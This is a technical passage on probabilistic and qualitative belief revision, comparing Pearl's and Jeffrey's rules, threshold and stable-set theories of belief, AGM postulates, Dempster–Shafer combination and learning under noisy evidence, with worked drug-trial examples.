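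Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules can also disagree about how to combine several test results. In the main example of *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, 5% of people have a disease. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Two tests come out positive and one negative. Pearl's rule multiplies the likelihoods of the three results and gives a 64% probability of disease. Jeffrey's rule gives 33%, which is the average of the probabilities after a single positive result (49%) and a single negative one (0.6%), weighted 2/3 and 1/3. With 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative results, Pearl's answer is practically 100%, while Jeffrey's is still 33%.

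If one person took all three tests and the tests' errors are independent, 64% is correct because it follows from ordinary conditioning. If three people took one test each, we should expect 33% of them to have the disease. Here, one rule gives the probability that an individual has the disease, and the other gives the expected share of a group that has it.

Specialists do not always keep these questions apart. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) describes sending a similar problem, with a less accurate test, to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics. Jacobs deliberately did not say whether all the tests were on the same person. Of the 17 who replied, several used Pearl's rule to find the new probability of disease and none used Jeffrey's. Yet some of them had calculated the likelihood of the three results in Jeffrey's way, as if each test were on a new person.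 The sample is too small to show how common this confusion is.

*Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves that Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules coincide when the observation is certain, and attributes their disagreement in other cases to the different types of evidence they take as input. According to *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025), Jeffrey's rule rescales the probabilities separately for each possible test result before combining them, whereas Pearl's rescales once, at the end. Under Pearl's rule, a result that was more probable beforehand therefore keeps its advantage.

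*Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) explains the order dependence of Jeffrey's rule much as Carnap did, by treating this kind of soft evidence as meaningful only relative to the agent's current belief. The two rules are also easy to confuse in practice. *Evidence or Marginal?* (2026) examines a type of artificial neuron that passes on probability distributions, and shows that a formula presented as an approximation of one rule is exactly the other rule.

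### What would settle the dispute

We can tell which kind of input a number is by asking what the agent would have concluded from a different starting probability. Suppose the doctor had initially given the drug a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.20. If the trial's Bayes factor is 9.33, she should have ended at about 0.90. If she would have ended at 0.70 from any starting point, then 0.70 is someone else's conclusion, which she is adopting.

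Experiments on whether people obey rigidity cannot distinguish between the two rules, because both satisfy it. A better experiment would give people different prior probabilities, show them all the same glimpse, and check whether they end with the same probability or change their odds by the same factor. That would show how people treat soft evidence, but not how they should treat it.

For the trial, records of past trials of the same size give a more direct estimate of the Bayes factor. The estimate is the frequency of favourable results among drugs that later proved effective, divided by their frequency among drugs that proved useless. It doesn't rely on anyone's prior opinion of the new drug. Nobody has such records for a voice on a recording or a bicycle seen at dusk. In those cases the agent may be aware only of its new opinion, so a type J input is the natural one. But if it remembers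 its old odds, it can divide the new odds by them and pass the resulting factor on to someone who started with a different opinion.

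## Whether yes-or-no belief can be read off probabilities

Spohn rejected definitions of belief in terms of probability and developed a separate theory of belief. The simplest such definition is the threshold view, on which an agent believes a sentence exactly when its probability reaches a fixed threshold t above one half. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke, who proposed something similar. If the view is right, belief is a coarse description of probability, and we need no separate theory of how beliefs change.

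Spohn's objection about conjunctions applies to the drug example. At the start, not-p has probability 0.80 and q has 0.64, but "not-p and q" has 0.56. With a threshold of 0.60, the agent believes that the drug does not work and believes that the earlier trial was sound, but does not believe their conjunction.

### The lottery paradox

With more sentences, an agent's beliefs can even contradict each other. This is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, present it with a fair lottery of three tickets and a threshold of 2/3. Each ticket has a probability of 2/3 of losing, so the agent believes that each one will lose. The agent is also certain that one of them will win. With a higher threshold, the paradox only needs more tickets, and a hundred are enough at 0.99.

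Requiring probability 1 for belief, as Baltag and Smets do, avoids the paradox but also rules out most ordinary beliefs. Early attempts to combine AGM revision with probabilities in this way met another difficulty, which Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues mention in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*. Many different probability functions make the same sentences certain, so an agent's new beliefs do not determine its new probabilities.

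### Giving up conjunction

An agent can also keep the threshold without believing every conjunction of its beliefs. Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, examine how such an agent's beliefs change. The agent conditions on the evidence E and then believes X exactly when P(X | E) is at least the threshold t.

This method can give a different result from AGM even when the agent learns something it already believed. Under AGM, the agent then keeps all its beliefs. But suppose the threshold is 0.75 in the drug example. The agent believes not-p (the drug does not work), at 0.80, and also "p or q", at 0.76. If it then learns not-p for certain, the probability of "p or q" falls to 0.56/0.80 = 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the agent stops believing it. Shear and Fitelson explain that when an agent believes something without being certain of it, learning it can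 still change the probabilities of other sentences.

They also prove that if E and X each have probability at least t, then P(X | E) is at least (2t − 1)/t. For a threshold of 0.9 this is about 0.89, so X can fall only slightly below the threshold. With a low threshold, learning E can move the agent from believing X to believing not-X. Suppose "E and X" has probability 0.2, and "E and not-X" and "not-E and X" have 0.4 each. At a threshold of 0.6 the agent believes both E and X, but once it learns E, not-X has probability 2/3 and the agent believes not-X. To rule this out, (2t − 1)/t must be greater than 1 − t, which simplifies to t² + t > 1. The threshold must therefore be above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

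These losses never occur if the agent's initial beliefs are closed under conjunction, because "E and X" then also has probability at least t, and P(X | E) = P(E and X)/P(E) is at least as high. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) extend the comparison to suppositions and interpret their results as support for the common claim that conditioning is the probabilistic version of AGM revision.

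Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out when threshold beliefs respect conjunction. Assume that every world has positive probability, and let S be the least probable sentence that reaches the threshold. The agent's beliefs respect conjunction exactly when each world where S is true is more probable than not-S. In the drug example, this holds for thresholds up to 0.56, above 0.76 and up to 0.80, and above 0.88. The condition is harder to meet when S is true in more worlds. If S is true in n worlds, each more probable than not-S, then not-S must have a probability below 1/(n + 1). An agent whose strongest belief leaves nine worlds open must therefore give that belief a probability above 0.9.

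Giving up the conjunction rule is consistent, but it removes much of the point of having beliefs. Someone who believes A and B wants to use both as premises without calculating their joint probability. If they had to check the probability of every combination first, they could reason with probabilities alone.

### Stable sets

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb keeps both conjunction and high probability by requiring the agent's strongest belief to be stable. A set of worlds is stable if its probability stays above one half whenever the agent learns something compatible with the set. (The definition also works with a higher threshold.) The most damaging evidence would eliminate all but one world in the set and none outside it. A set is therefore stable exactly when each of its worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined.

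Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, distinguishes two versions of Leitgeb's theory. Under the 2013 stability rule, the agent believes whatever is true throughout the smallest stable set. The later version, which Leitgeb calls the Humean thesis, lets the agent use any stable set. Choosing a stable set amounts to choosing a threshold, because the condition for stability is the same one Flaminio and colleagues found for conjunction. In both versions, an agent who believes two sentences also believes their conjunction, because if each sentence is true throughout a set, so is their conjunction.

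In a fair lottery, the only stable set contains every ticket, because any excluded ticket would be as likely to win as any included one. The agent therefore believes that some ticket will win, but has no belief about whether any particular ticket will win, even if there are a million of them. This avoids the contradiction, but many people would say they believe their own ticket will lose.

Stable sets are also nested if every world has positive probability. Suppose that two stable sets each contained a world missing from the other. Each of these worlds would have to be more probable than everything outside its own set, including the other world. This is impossible, so one set must contain the other.

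Delgrande and colleagues use the nesting to turn probabilities into a plausibility order. The smallest stable set forms the top layer. The agent then removes these worlds, finds the smallest set that is stable among the rest, and makes that the second layer, continuing until no worlds remain. In the drug example, the steps are:

- "Not-p and q" has probability 0.56, more than the 0.44 outside it, so it is stable alone and comes first.
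- Adding "not-p and not-q" gives another stable set, because its 0.24 exceeds the remaining 0.20. It comes second.
- Adding "p and not-q" gives a third, because 0.12 exceeds 0.08. It comes third, and "p and q" comes last.

This is the order that the example assumed. If the agent revises by choosing the best A-worlds in such an order, its revisions satisfy all eight AGM postulates. Delgrande and colleagues also prove the converse: for every AGM revision of a set of beliefs, there is a probability function that generates it. The two theories therefore fit together well in a static sense, but whether they still fit after the probabilities change is a harder question.

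### Revising with Jeffrey's rule

Delgrande and colleagues use Jeffrey's rule to update the probabilities. An agent that revises by A raises the probability of A to some number s below 1. The result agrees with AGM only if the best A-worlds under the old order form the smallest stable set under the new probabilities, and this requirement puts two limits on s.

First, the best A-worlds must form a stable set at all. Let B be the set of the best A-worlds and w the least probable world in it. After the update, w has probability s · P(w)/P(A), and the worlds outside B together have 1 − s · P(B)/P(A). The first number must exceed the second, which gives the lower bound

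s > P(A) / (P(w) + P(B)).

Second, no smaller part of B may be stable, or the agent would believe more than AGM allows. For every non-empty part X of B other than B itself, with v as the least probable world in X, this gives the upper bound

s ≤ P(A) / (P(v) + P(X)).

In one example, a patient's probability of having a sore back is 0.165. A sore back is connected with arthritis, which also causes swollen fingers. The change in belief satisfies AGM only if evidence of a sore back raises its probability above about 0.87 but no higher than 0.94. In that range, the agent believes that the patient has a sore back and that she either has arthritis or has no swollen fingers. Above 0.94, the agent also rules out arthritis without swollen fingers, which AGM does not permit on this evidence.

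In the drug example, "p and not-q" is the only best p-world. The lower bound is therefore 0.20/(0.12 + 0.12), or about 0.833, and there is no upper bound below 1. Setting the probability of p at different values has these effects:

| New probability of p | The agent's strongest belief |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | p or q |
| above 0.714, up to 0.833 | p |
| above 0.833 | p and not-q |

When p has a probability of 0.70, the two p-worlds have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.28. They do not form a stable set, because 0.28 is less than the total probability of 0.30 outside the set. The smallest stable set also contains "not-p and q", so the agent gives up its belief in not-p without coming to believe p. Neither lexicographic nor conservative upgrade allowed this response. The limits are easier to interpret as Bayes factors. The agent comes to believe p if the evidence multiplies the odds of p by more than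 10, and reaches the conclusion that AGM requires if it multiplies them by more than 20. The small trial's factor of 9.33 is just below the first limit.

When s is above 0.833, the new plausibility order is the same as after a lexicographic upgrade, so evidence strong enough to satisfy AGM here is also strong enough for the belief in p to survive the audit. No value of s corresponds to the conservative upgrade.

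### Which postulates can fail

Sometimes no value of s meets both limits. Delgrande and colleagues consider three worlds with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, where A is true in the first two. No smaller set of these worlds is stable, so the agent starts with no beliefs, and under AGM it should come to believe A and nothing stronger. Raising the probability of A to s gives the first two worlds probabilities of 2s/3 and s/3. The agent believes A only if s/3 exceeds the third world's probability, 1 − s, so s must be above 0.75. But then the first world has a probability above one half, so the agent believes that this is the actual world, which is stronger than A.

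In this case the Inclusion postulate fails. It requires an agent's new beliefs to follow from its old beliefs together with the evidence. A related postulate about revision by conjunctions can fail for the same reason. The other AGM postulates hold whenever s is above the lower bound, except that the agent ignores contradictory inputs in Delgrande and colleagues' account, whereas in AGM it accepts them and believes everything. Delgrande and colleagues suggest that Inclusion may be too strict in a probabilistic setting. That seems right, since evidence for A can reasonably also settle which of two A-worlds is more credible.

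The Darwiche–Pearl conditions for repeated revision hold if we compare worlds by probability alone, because Jeffrey's rule preserves the probability ratios between worlds within A and within not-A. They can fail for the order built from stable sets, even when all the AGM postulates hold. For example, four worlds near the bottom of the order might have probabilities in the ratio 45 : 25 : 20 : 10, with A false only in the second. The first three tie, because no smaller group of them is stable among the four. If the agent raises the probability of A so that the ratio becomes 54 : 10 : 24 : 12, the first world becomes more probable than the other three combined. It then moves ahead of the third, although both are A-worlds and their relative probability has not changed.

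Delgrande and colleagues prove weaker versions of the first three conditions, under which a strict preference may become a tie but never reverses. They think the weakening may be an advantage for the condition on not-A worlds, which critics already considered too strong.

### Conditioning and AGM revision give different beliefs

An agent with both probabilities and beliefs can respond to new evidence by conditioning its probabilities and then deriving its beliefs from them, or by revising its beliefs directly using the plausibility order. Lin and Kelly say that a theory tracks conditioning if the two methods always produce the same beliefs.

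AGM revision and conditioning with the stability rule disagree in the drug example. Suppose the small trial has raised the probability of p to 0.70, so that three worlds are tied as most plausible and "not-p and not-q" is the least plausible. The audit then makes q certain. AGM revision keeps the two q-worlds, which are tied, so the agent suspends judgement about p. Conditioning gives "p and q" a probability of 0.57, which makes it stable by itself, so by the stability rule the agent now believes that the drug works, even though the audit lowered the probability of p from 0.70 to 0.57.

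If the audit had found that the earlier trial was botched, conditioning would have raised the probability of p to 0.82, and the agent would have believed p in that case too. So the agent knows that it will believe p however the audit turns out, but it doesn't believe p now. Mierzewski gives a simpler case with an urn of four red, three green and three blue balls. An agent that learns whether a drawn ball is green will believe that the ball is not blue, whether or not it is green, but doesn't believe this beforehand. Mierzewski leaves it to the reader to judge how irrational this is. In the drug example it looks like a serious fault, because the agent starts to believe p in response to evidence against p.

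Lin and Kelly prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. They rely on two AGM principles: Inclusion, and Preservation, which says that an agent keeps all its old beliefs if the evidence is compatible with them. They consider rules that take an agent from its probabilities to its beliefs about a question with at least three possible answers, and call a rule sensible if it meets four conditions:

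- For each answer, there is a whole region of probability functions, however small, where the agent believes that answer.
- There is also a region where it believes only that one of several answers is true.
- It never believes a contradiction.
- If it believes an answer, it still does when its probabilities move straight towards certainty in that answer.

The theorem states that no sensible rule that tracks conditioning satisfies both Inclusion and Preservation. The proof shows that a rule with all the other properties would violate the second condition, because it would require the agent to settle on a single answer for almost all probability functions. AGM includes both principles, so no sensible rule can make AGM revision track conditioning.

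Leitgeb's later theory keeps AGM by relaxing the link with probability. After conditioning, the agent may choose a larger stable set than the smallest, and AGM revision always yields a stable set. But the threshold for belief may then have to change with the evidence, and Mierzewski sees no clear reason to change it unless one already accepts AGM on other grounds. Mierzewski instead keeps the smallest stable set and gives up Inclusion. The resulting revisions track conditioning by definition, but no plausibility order can represent them. They require more complicated axioms, which in effect encode facts about probability.

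Lin and Kelly themselves give up Preservation. In their example, at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. We believe that one of them does, mainly because Nogot has shown us car keys and a driving licence. We then learn that Nogot does not own a Ford. This is compatible with our belief but removes our main reason for it, so we should be free to drop it.

Their own rule compares worlds in pairs. The agent rules out a world if some other world is more than t times as probable, where t is now a threshold for odds. If Nogot owns the Ford with probability 0.60, Havit with probability 0.22 and nobody with probability 0.18, an agent with an odds threshold of 3 rules out only "nobody", since 0.60/0.18 is about 3.3. If the agent then learns that Nogot has no Ford, it suspends judgement between Havit and nobody, because the odds between them are only about 1.2 to 1. The rule tracks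 conditioning because conditioning never changes the odds between the worlds that remain. In the drug example, the same odds threshold leaves the agent undecided about p both after the trial and after the audit, which avoids the stability rule's strange result.

### Belief relative to a question

Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, give up both Preservation and Inclusion. On their account, an agent has beliefs only relative to a question. The agent ranks the possible answers from most to least probable and selects them in order until the total probability of those selected reaches the threshold, also including any answers tied with the last one. It then believes that one of the selected answers is true. This guarantees that every belief has a high probability and that an agent who believes two claims also believes their conjunction.

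They illustrate the account with an agent that flips a fair coin until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.99, the agent believes that heads will come within seven flips (probability 127/128). If the first flip lands tails, it believes only that heads will come by the eighth flip, and no longer that heads will come by the seventh. The agent is right to drop that belief, but doing so violates Preservation, because tails on the first flip was compatible with its old beliefs. If the agent instead learns, before seeing any flips, that heads came within seven, it concludes that heads came within six. This violates Inclusion, because the agent forms a new belief on learning something it already believed.

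The accounts can now be compared by the principles they keep:

| Account | Studied by | Conjunction | Tracks conditioning | Preservation | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold belief | Shear and Fitelson | no | yes | no | yes |
| AGM revision on stable sets | Delgrande and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Smallest stable set after conditioning | Mierzewski | yes | yes | yes | no |
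| Odds threshold | Lin and Kelly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Most probable answers | Goodman and Salow | yes | yes | no | no |

Preservation seems the best principle to give up. It is plausible for beliefs the agent treats as certain. But a belief with a probability below 1 can depend on one likely possibility, and evidence against that possibility should be able to undermine the belief.

But the odds threshold can lead an agent to believe something improbable. Goodman and Salow describe a deck, from which someone is about to draw a card, that is either ordinary, with probability 0.9, or a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. If the worlds specify both the deck and the card, each world with the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017, while the single world with the trick deck has a probability of 0.1. With an odds threshold of 5, the agent rules out every world with the ordinary deck and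 believes that the deck is the trick one, although the probability of this is only 0.1. The agent would avoid this mistake if it asked only which kind of deck it was holding.

### Fine-grained possibilities

Stable sets are also sensitive to how finely the agent divides the possibilities, but in their case the usual result is too little belief. Suppose the agent in the drug example also considers how an unrelated fair coin will land. Each of the four worlds splits into two equal halves, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04 per half. The two "not-p and q" worlds no longer form a stable set, because each has 0.28 and the worlds outside together have 0.44. Adding the next pair does not help, since each has 0.12 and the remaining worlds together have 0.20. Adding the third pair also fails, since 0.06 is less than 0.08. Only the set of all eight worlds is stable, so the agent loses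 all its beliefs about the drug and the earlier trial.

The repeated coin flips show the same weakness. With a fair coin, the first heads is exactly as likely to come on flip n as on any later flip taken together, so the only stable set is the set of all possibilities. The agent therefore cannot believe that heads will come within a million flips. If the coin favours heads even slightly, the first flip alone forms a stable set, and by the stability rule the agent believes that heads will come at once. The agent cannot hold any of the moderate beliefs in between, whatever the coin's bias.

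A defender of stability can reply that belief is always relative to a question, as do Lin and Kelly, and Goodman and Salow. This helps in some cases. If someone will flip a fair coin 100 times, all exact sequences are equally probable, so an agent that asks which sequence will occur believes nothing about it. If the agent asks only how many heads there will be, the smallest stable set runs from 25 to 75, and it is reasonable to believe that the number falls in that range. Likewise, a discussion about a drug can easily leave out the question of how the unrelated coin will land.

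But a coarse question makes it harder to predict how beliefs will change, because evidence can shift the odds between its answers without ruling any out. Suppose that Goodman and Salow's agent asks only whether the deck is ordinary, with a threshold of 0.85, and believes that it is. When the agent draws the ace of spades, the probability of the trick deck rises to just over 0.85. The agent now believes that the deck is a trick deck, even though the draw was compatible with everything it believed before. Such a reversal cannot happen under Goodman and Salow's account if the question is fine enough to include the evidence.

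The threshold view does not have this problem, since not-p has a probability of 0.80 however finely the agent divides the worlds. An agent that uses stable sets cannot always avoid the problem by choosing a coarse question, because Jeffrey's rule gives wrong results unless the cells include whatever might undermine the evidence. In the drug example, suppose the agent allows an 11% chance, independent of p and q, that someone will mix up the new trial's records. "Not-p and q, with no mix-up" then has a probability of just under one half. The smallest stable set leaves both p and q open, so the agent loses its beliefs about the drug and the earlier trial before the new trial has reported.

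## What to believe when experiments contradict each other

So far, the agent in the drug example has seen one small trial and an audit of an older one. Suppose that a second small trial, of the same size and quality as the first, now finds against the drug. The agent then has equally strong evidence for p and for not-p. From the usual starting opinions, the theories lead to these final opinions about the drug:

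| How the agent treats the trials | Favourable trial first | Unfavourable trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factors of 9.33 and 1/9.33 | p 0.20 | p 0.20 |
| Stated probabilities for p of 0.70 and 0.30 | p 0.30 | p 0.70 |
| Rank shifts of 3 | believes not-p, firmness 2 | believes not-p, firmness 2 |
| Stated firmness of 1 | believes not-p, firmness 1 | believes p, firmness 1 |
| Lexicographic or conservative upgrades | believes not-p | believes p |
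| Hard announcements | no worlds left | no worlds left |

If an agent treats two contradictory trials as equal and opposite Bayes factors or rank shifts, they cancel, and the agent returns to its original opinion of p. If each trial instead sets the probability or firmness of p, the later one overwrites the earlier one. Treating both as hard announcements leaves no possible worlds, because the first deletes every world where p has one truth value and the second deletes the rest. In van Benthem's logic, only true sentences can be announced as hard information, so an agent that treats both trials this way has misclassified at least one of them.

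With upgrades, the agent also ends up believing the later trial, but the two kinds of upgrade leave different orders. Lexicographic upgrades with p and then not-p produce the same order as an upgrade with not-p alone, because the second upgrade re-sorts the worlds by whether p is true, as the first did. In the drug example this restores the original order, but only because both not-p worlds started on top, so an agent that initially believed p would not get its old order back.

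Conservative upgrades with p and then not-p do not restore the order even here. The first moves "p and not-q" to the top, and the second puts "not-p and q" above it, so "not-p and not-q" falls from second to third. The agent again believes that the drug does not work and that the earlier trial was sound. But if an audit finds that the earlier trial was botched, the agent will now conclude that the drug works, whereas at the start it would have concluded that the drug does not. The two trials should have cancelled out, but they changed the agent's conditional beliefs in a way the evidence does not justify.

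Opposite verdicts should cancel out for p, but a conflict between trials can also be evidence about the trials. Suppose one laboratory handled both sets of records and may have mixed them up, with the same probabilities as in the earlier mix-up example. Opposite verdicts then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the records are sound and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they were mixed up. The agent's probability for a mix-up rises from 0.10 to about 0.24, while the probability of p stays at 0.20.

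### Ten results against one

Suppose the agent reads eleven weaker trials. The first ten favour p, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5, and the last counts against p with the same strength. If the trials are independent, the odds of p rise from 1/4 to 1/4 × 1.5⁹, or about 9.6, which gives p a probability of about 0.91. The last trial only lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.91. Ranks give a similar result. If each trial shifts p by one grade, the agent goes from believing not-p with firmness 2 to believing p with firmness 7.

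An agent that upgrades lexicographically or conservatively after each trial ends up believing not-p, even if a thousand favourable trials preceded the last one. This happens because both kinds of upgrade satisfy AGM's success postulate for factual sentences. Van Benthem and Smets point out that this postulate gives the latest input so much weight that it can suddenly override a long history of contrary experience. The same problem arises if the agent reads each trial as setting the probability of p to 0.60 or 0.40, since it ends at 0.40 regardless of the earlier results.

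If the agent declines to upgrade with p because one such weak trial does not amount to information that p, as a defender of upgrades might suggest, it ignores all ten trials, even though together they multiply the odds by about 58. Theories that let the agent reject an input, or accept only part of it, have the same drawback. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) extends partial acceptance to inputs that report changes in the world. An agent could use such a theory to reject the eleventh trial, but none of the first ten was stronger, so the agent needs a way to combine their evidence before it can treat them differently from the eleventh.

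The figure of 0.91 assumes that the results are independent. If the ten favourable results are ten analyses of the same patients, together they may count for little more than a single factor of 1.5. The unfavourable trial would then cancel them, and p would return to about 0.20. The agent also needs to know whether it has seen all the trials, because ten favourable results out of eleven are much weaker evidence if other unfavourable results went unpublished.

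### Keeping contradictory evidence side by side

Some logicians store the evidence itself so that the latest input does not override the rest. In *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2018) represent each piece of evidence as the set of worlds in which the source's report is true. No piece may contradict itself, but pieces can be false and can contradict each other. The agent has evidence for a sentence if at least one piece entails it. It can have evidence for p and evidence for q without having evidence for "p and q" if no single piece entails both.

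The agent forms beliefs by grouping its evidence into scenarios. A scenario is a consistent collection of evidence to which none of the agent's other evidence can be added without contradiction. The agent believes whatever follows from every scenario. Suppose that it has one report of p, one of not-p and one of q. One scenario contains the reports of p and q, and the other contains those of not-p and q. The agent therefore believes q and suspends judgement about p, regardless of the order in which the reports arrived.

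The evidence also orders worlds by plausibility. One world is at least as plausible as another if it fits every piece of evidence that the other fits. Here "p and q" is more plausible than "p and not-q", and "not-p and q" is more plausible than "not-p and not-q". But "p and q" and "not-p and q" are incomparable, because each fits a report that the other does not. Van Benthem and colleagues give complete axiom systems for these logics of evidence and belief.

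Suspending judgement is reasonable when two equally strong trials conflict and the agent had no prior opinion about the drug. It is less reasonable when ten trials oppose one, but the agent still does so. Ten reports of p correspond to the same set of worlds, so they count as one piece of evidence. The reports become different sets if the worlds also specify which trials were sound, as in "p, and trial 1 was sound" and "p, and trial 2 was sound". But a scenario is any consistent collection of reports, however small, to which no other report can be consistently added. The ten favourable reports form one scenario and the unfavourable report forms another by itself, so the agent still suspends judgement. A single contrary report, however weak, can block a belief regardless of how much evidence supports it.

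### Degrees of support

Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, add numbers to a related account based on topology, the mathematics of open sets. In that account, the agent may join pieces of evidence with "and" and "or". An argument for a sentence is any consistent combination that entails it, and a justification is an argument that no other argument contradicts. Topologically, justifications are the dense open sets, which overlap every non-empty open set. The agent believes a sentence if it has a justification for it. If the reports are p, not-p and q, the agent has arguments for all three but a justification only for q. With finitely many worlds, this account yields the same beliefs as the scenarios do.

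The numbers come from Dempster–Shafer theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of worlds instead of single worlds. A trial that supports p to degree 0.6 puts a mass of 0.6 on p and the remaining 0.4 on the set of all worlds. The 0.4 represents uncertainty and does not count in favour of not-p. An agent's degree of belief in a sentence is the total mass on sets that entail it. To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses and assigns each product to the overlap of the two sets:

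m(C) = Σ m₁(A) · m₂(B) / (1 − k), summed over all A and B whose overlap is C.

Here k is the conflict, the sum of the products for all pairs of sets with no overlap. Dividing by 1 − k makes the remaining masses sum to 1.

Suppose one trial supports p to degree 0.6 and another supports not-p to degree 0.6. The conflict between them is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Of the remaining 0.64, p and not-p get 0.24 each and the set of all worlds gets 0.16. After dividing these by 0.64, the agent believes each of p and not-p to degree 0.375, with 0.25 uncommitted. Before it saw the trials, both degrees were 0. The theory thus distinguishes balanced evidence from no evidence, whereas two Bayes factors that cancel leave a probability unchanged.

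Dempster's rule also takes into account how many results favor each side. A result with a Bayes factor of 1.5 for p gives p a degree of support of 1/3, because it leaves p with its full weight of 1 and not-p with a weight of 2/3. Ten such results for p and one against give degrees of belief of about 0.97 in p and 0.01 in not-p. If the agent also combines them with its prior of 0.20, its degree of belief in p is 0.91, the same as with Bayes factors.

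### Zadeh's objection

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. In the usual version, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, where the product of the two values is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by 0.0001, which gives a degree of belief of 1 to a tumour that both doctors considered very unlikely.

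The inputs are part of the problem. The first doctor gave concussion no weight and the second gave meningitis none, so a tumour is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out. Multiplying likelihoods of 0.99, 0.01 and 0 leads to the same conclusion in ordinary probability theory. If the agent instead thinks each doctor might be entirely wrong and moves 10% of each doctor's mass to the set of all worlds, the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 0.47 each and a tumour 0.01, which is sensible.

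But this does not fully answer Zadeh, because the agent must notice the problem before correcting the inputs. A conflict of 0.9999 is a strong sign that at least one doctor is unreliable, but the division removes that sign from the result. An agent that uses Dempster's rule should therefore record the conflict as well as the final degrees. The mix-up example takes conflict into account within probability theory by treating unreliability as a possibility that becomes more probable when the results disagree.

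Pinto Prieto and colleagues let the agent choose how demanding to be about the arguments it uses. In their example, a fully autonomous car and a car that only warns its driver have the same sensors. The sensors report with 90% certainty that a moving object is ahead, with 75% that it is a motorbike, and with 45% that it is a pedestrian. The last two reports could come from separate classifiers that have both detected a motorcyclist without a helmet. The autonomous car uses every argument, as Dempster's rule does, and its degree of belief that the object is a pedestrian is 0.17. The driver-assist car uses only arguments that no others contradict, so its degree of belief in a pedestrian is 0. Both cars believe to degree 0.90 that the object is moving.

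The two systems can reasonably behave differently with the same beliefs. A fully autonomous car should brake at a 17% chance of a pedestrian because a collision would be terrible, while a warning system may reasonably stay silent at 17% because false alarms distract the driver. Changing the beliefs to suit the purpose makes it harder to tell what the sensor evidence supports. The stricter standard also fails in the ten-to-one case, since one report of not-p, however weak, reduces the degree of belief in p to 0. The model can also take a lot of computation. Pinto Prieto and colleagues prove that computing its degrees of belief is in general as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient method.

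### Finding the truth despite errors

Another defence of upgrades is based on where an agent's beliefs end up in the long run. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets ask whether an agent that revises its beliefs after each observation will eventually settle on the actual world. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) uses their framework. A stream of observations is sound if every observation is true, and complete if it eventually includes every true sentence that the agent could observe. A method learns a set of possible worlds if, for some initial order, the agent eventually identifies the actual world and never changes its mind again, whichever world in the set is actual and whichever sound and complete stream the agent receives. A method is universal if it can learn every set of worlds that any method can learn.

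Deleting worlds and lexicographic upgrade are both universal on such streams, but conservative upgrade is not. Suppose a drug causes headaches, nausea or both, and patients report only the side effects they have. The doctor considers one side effect more plausible than two. With conservative upgrades, a report of headaches puts "headaches only" on top, and a report of nausea then puts "nausea only" on top. If the drug causes both, the doctor never finds out. With lexicographic upgrades, the report of headaches moves both headache worlds above "nausea only", and the report of nausea then makes "both" the most plausible. Ranking "both" higher at the start would not fix conservative upgrade, because reports of headaches alone would then never make "headaches only" the single best world.

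Conservative upgrade does better when the agent can observe negative facts as well as positive ones. Baccini and colleagues prove that it can then learn any finite set of worlds if the agent starts by treating them all as equally plausible. But this guarantee depends on every observation being true.

To allow for errors, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets define a fair stream as one that is complete, contains only finitely many false observations, and later includes the negation of each false observation. Deleting worlds fails on fair streams, because the first error can permanently delete the actual world. Lexicographic upgrade still succeeds, because a later upgrade with not-A cancels an earlier one with A, as it did with the two drug trials. The agent ends up with the order it would have had without the corrected errors.

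Baccini and colleagues use a stream of reports that fits the drug example to show that conservative upgrade fails. Suppose that the drug works and the earlier trial was botched, and that the agent initially considers all four worlds equally plausible. It receives the reports q, not-p and p, and then not-q forever. The first two reports are false, and the later ones correct them. But the third report moves only "p and q" to the top, since the agent still believes q. When not-q arrives, the two not-q worlds are still tied, so they move to the top together. The agent therefore remains undecided about p forever, even though it received the true report of p after the false one. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, a 2023 paper in the same framework, compares the three methods for agents whose biases distort how they revise their beliefs.

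These results support lexicographic upgrade over conservative upgrade, but they do not justify using it for noisy trials. They describe what an agent believes in the limit, not what it believes after eleven trials. Errors in a fair stream also eventually stop, but small trials will keep producing wrong results for as long as people run them. Suppose each trial gives the right verdict with probability 0.6, so the Bayes factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the drug works, about 40% of the results will count against it. An agent using lexicographic upgrade will disbelieve p after every one of these, even after a million trials. With Bayes factors, the probability of p approaches 1.

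### When the search decides the result

Results can also contradict each other because of choices the experimenters made. This is well documented in machine learning, where researchers compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters to fit data. Researchers first have to choose each optimizer's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. When they compare two optimizers, they usually try a limited set of hyperparameter values for each and report the best result.

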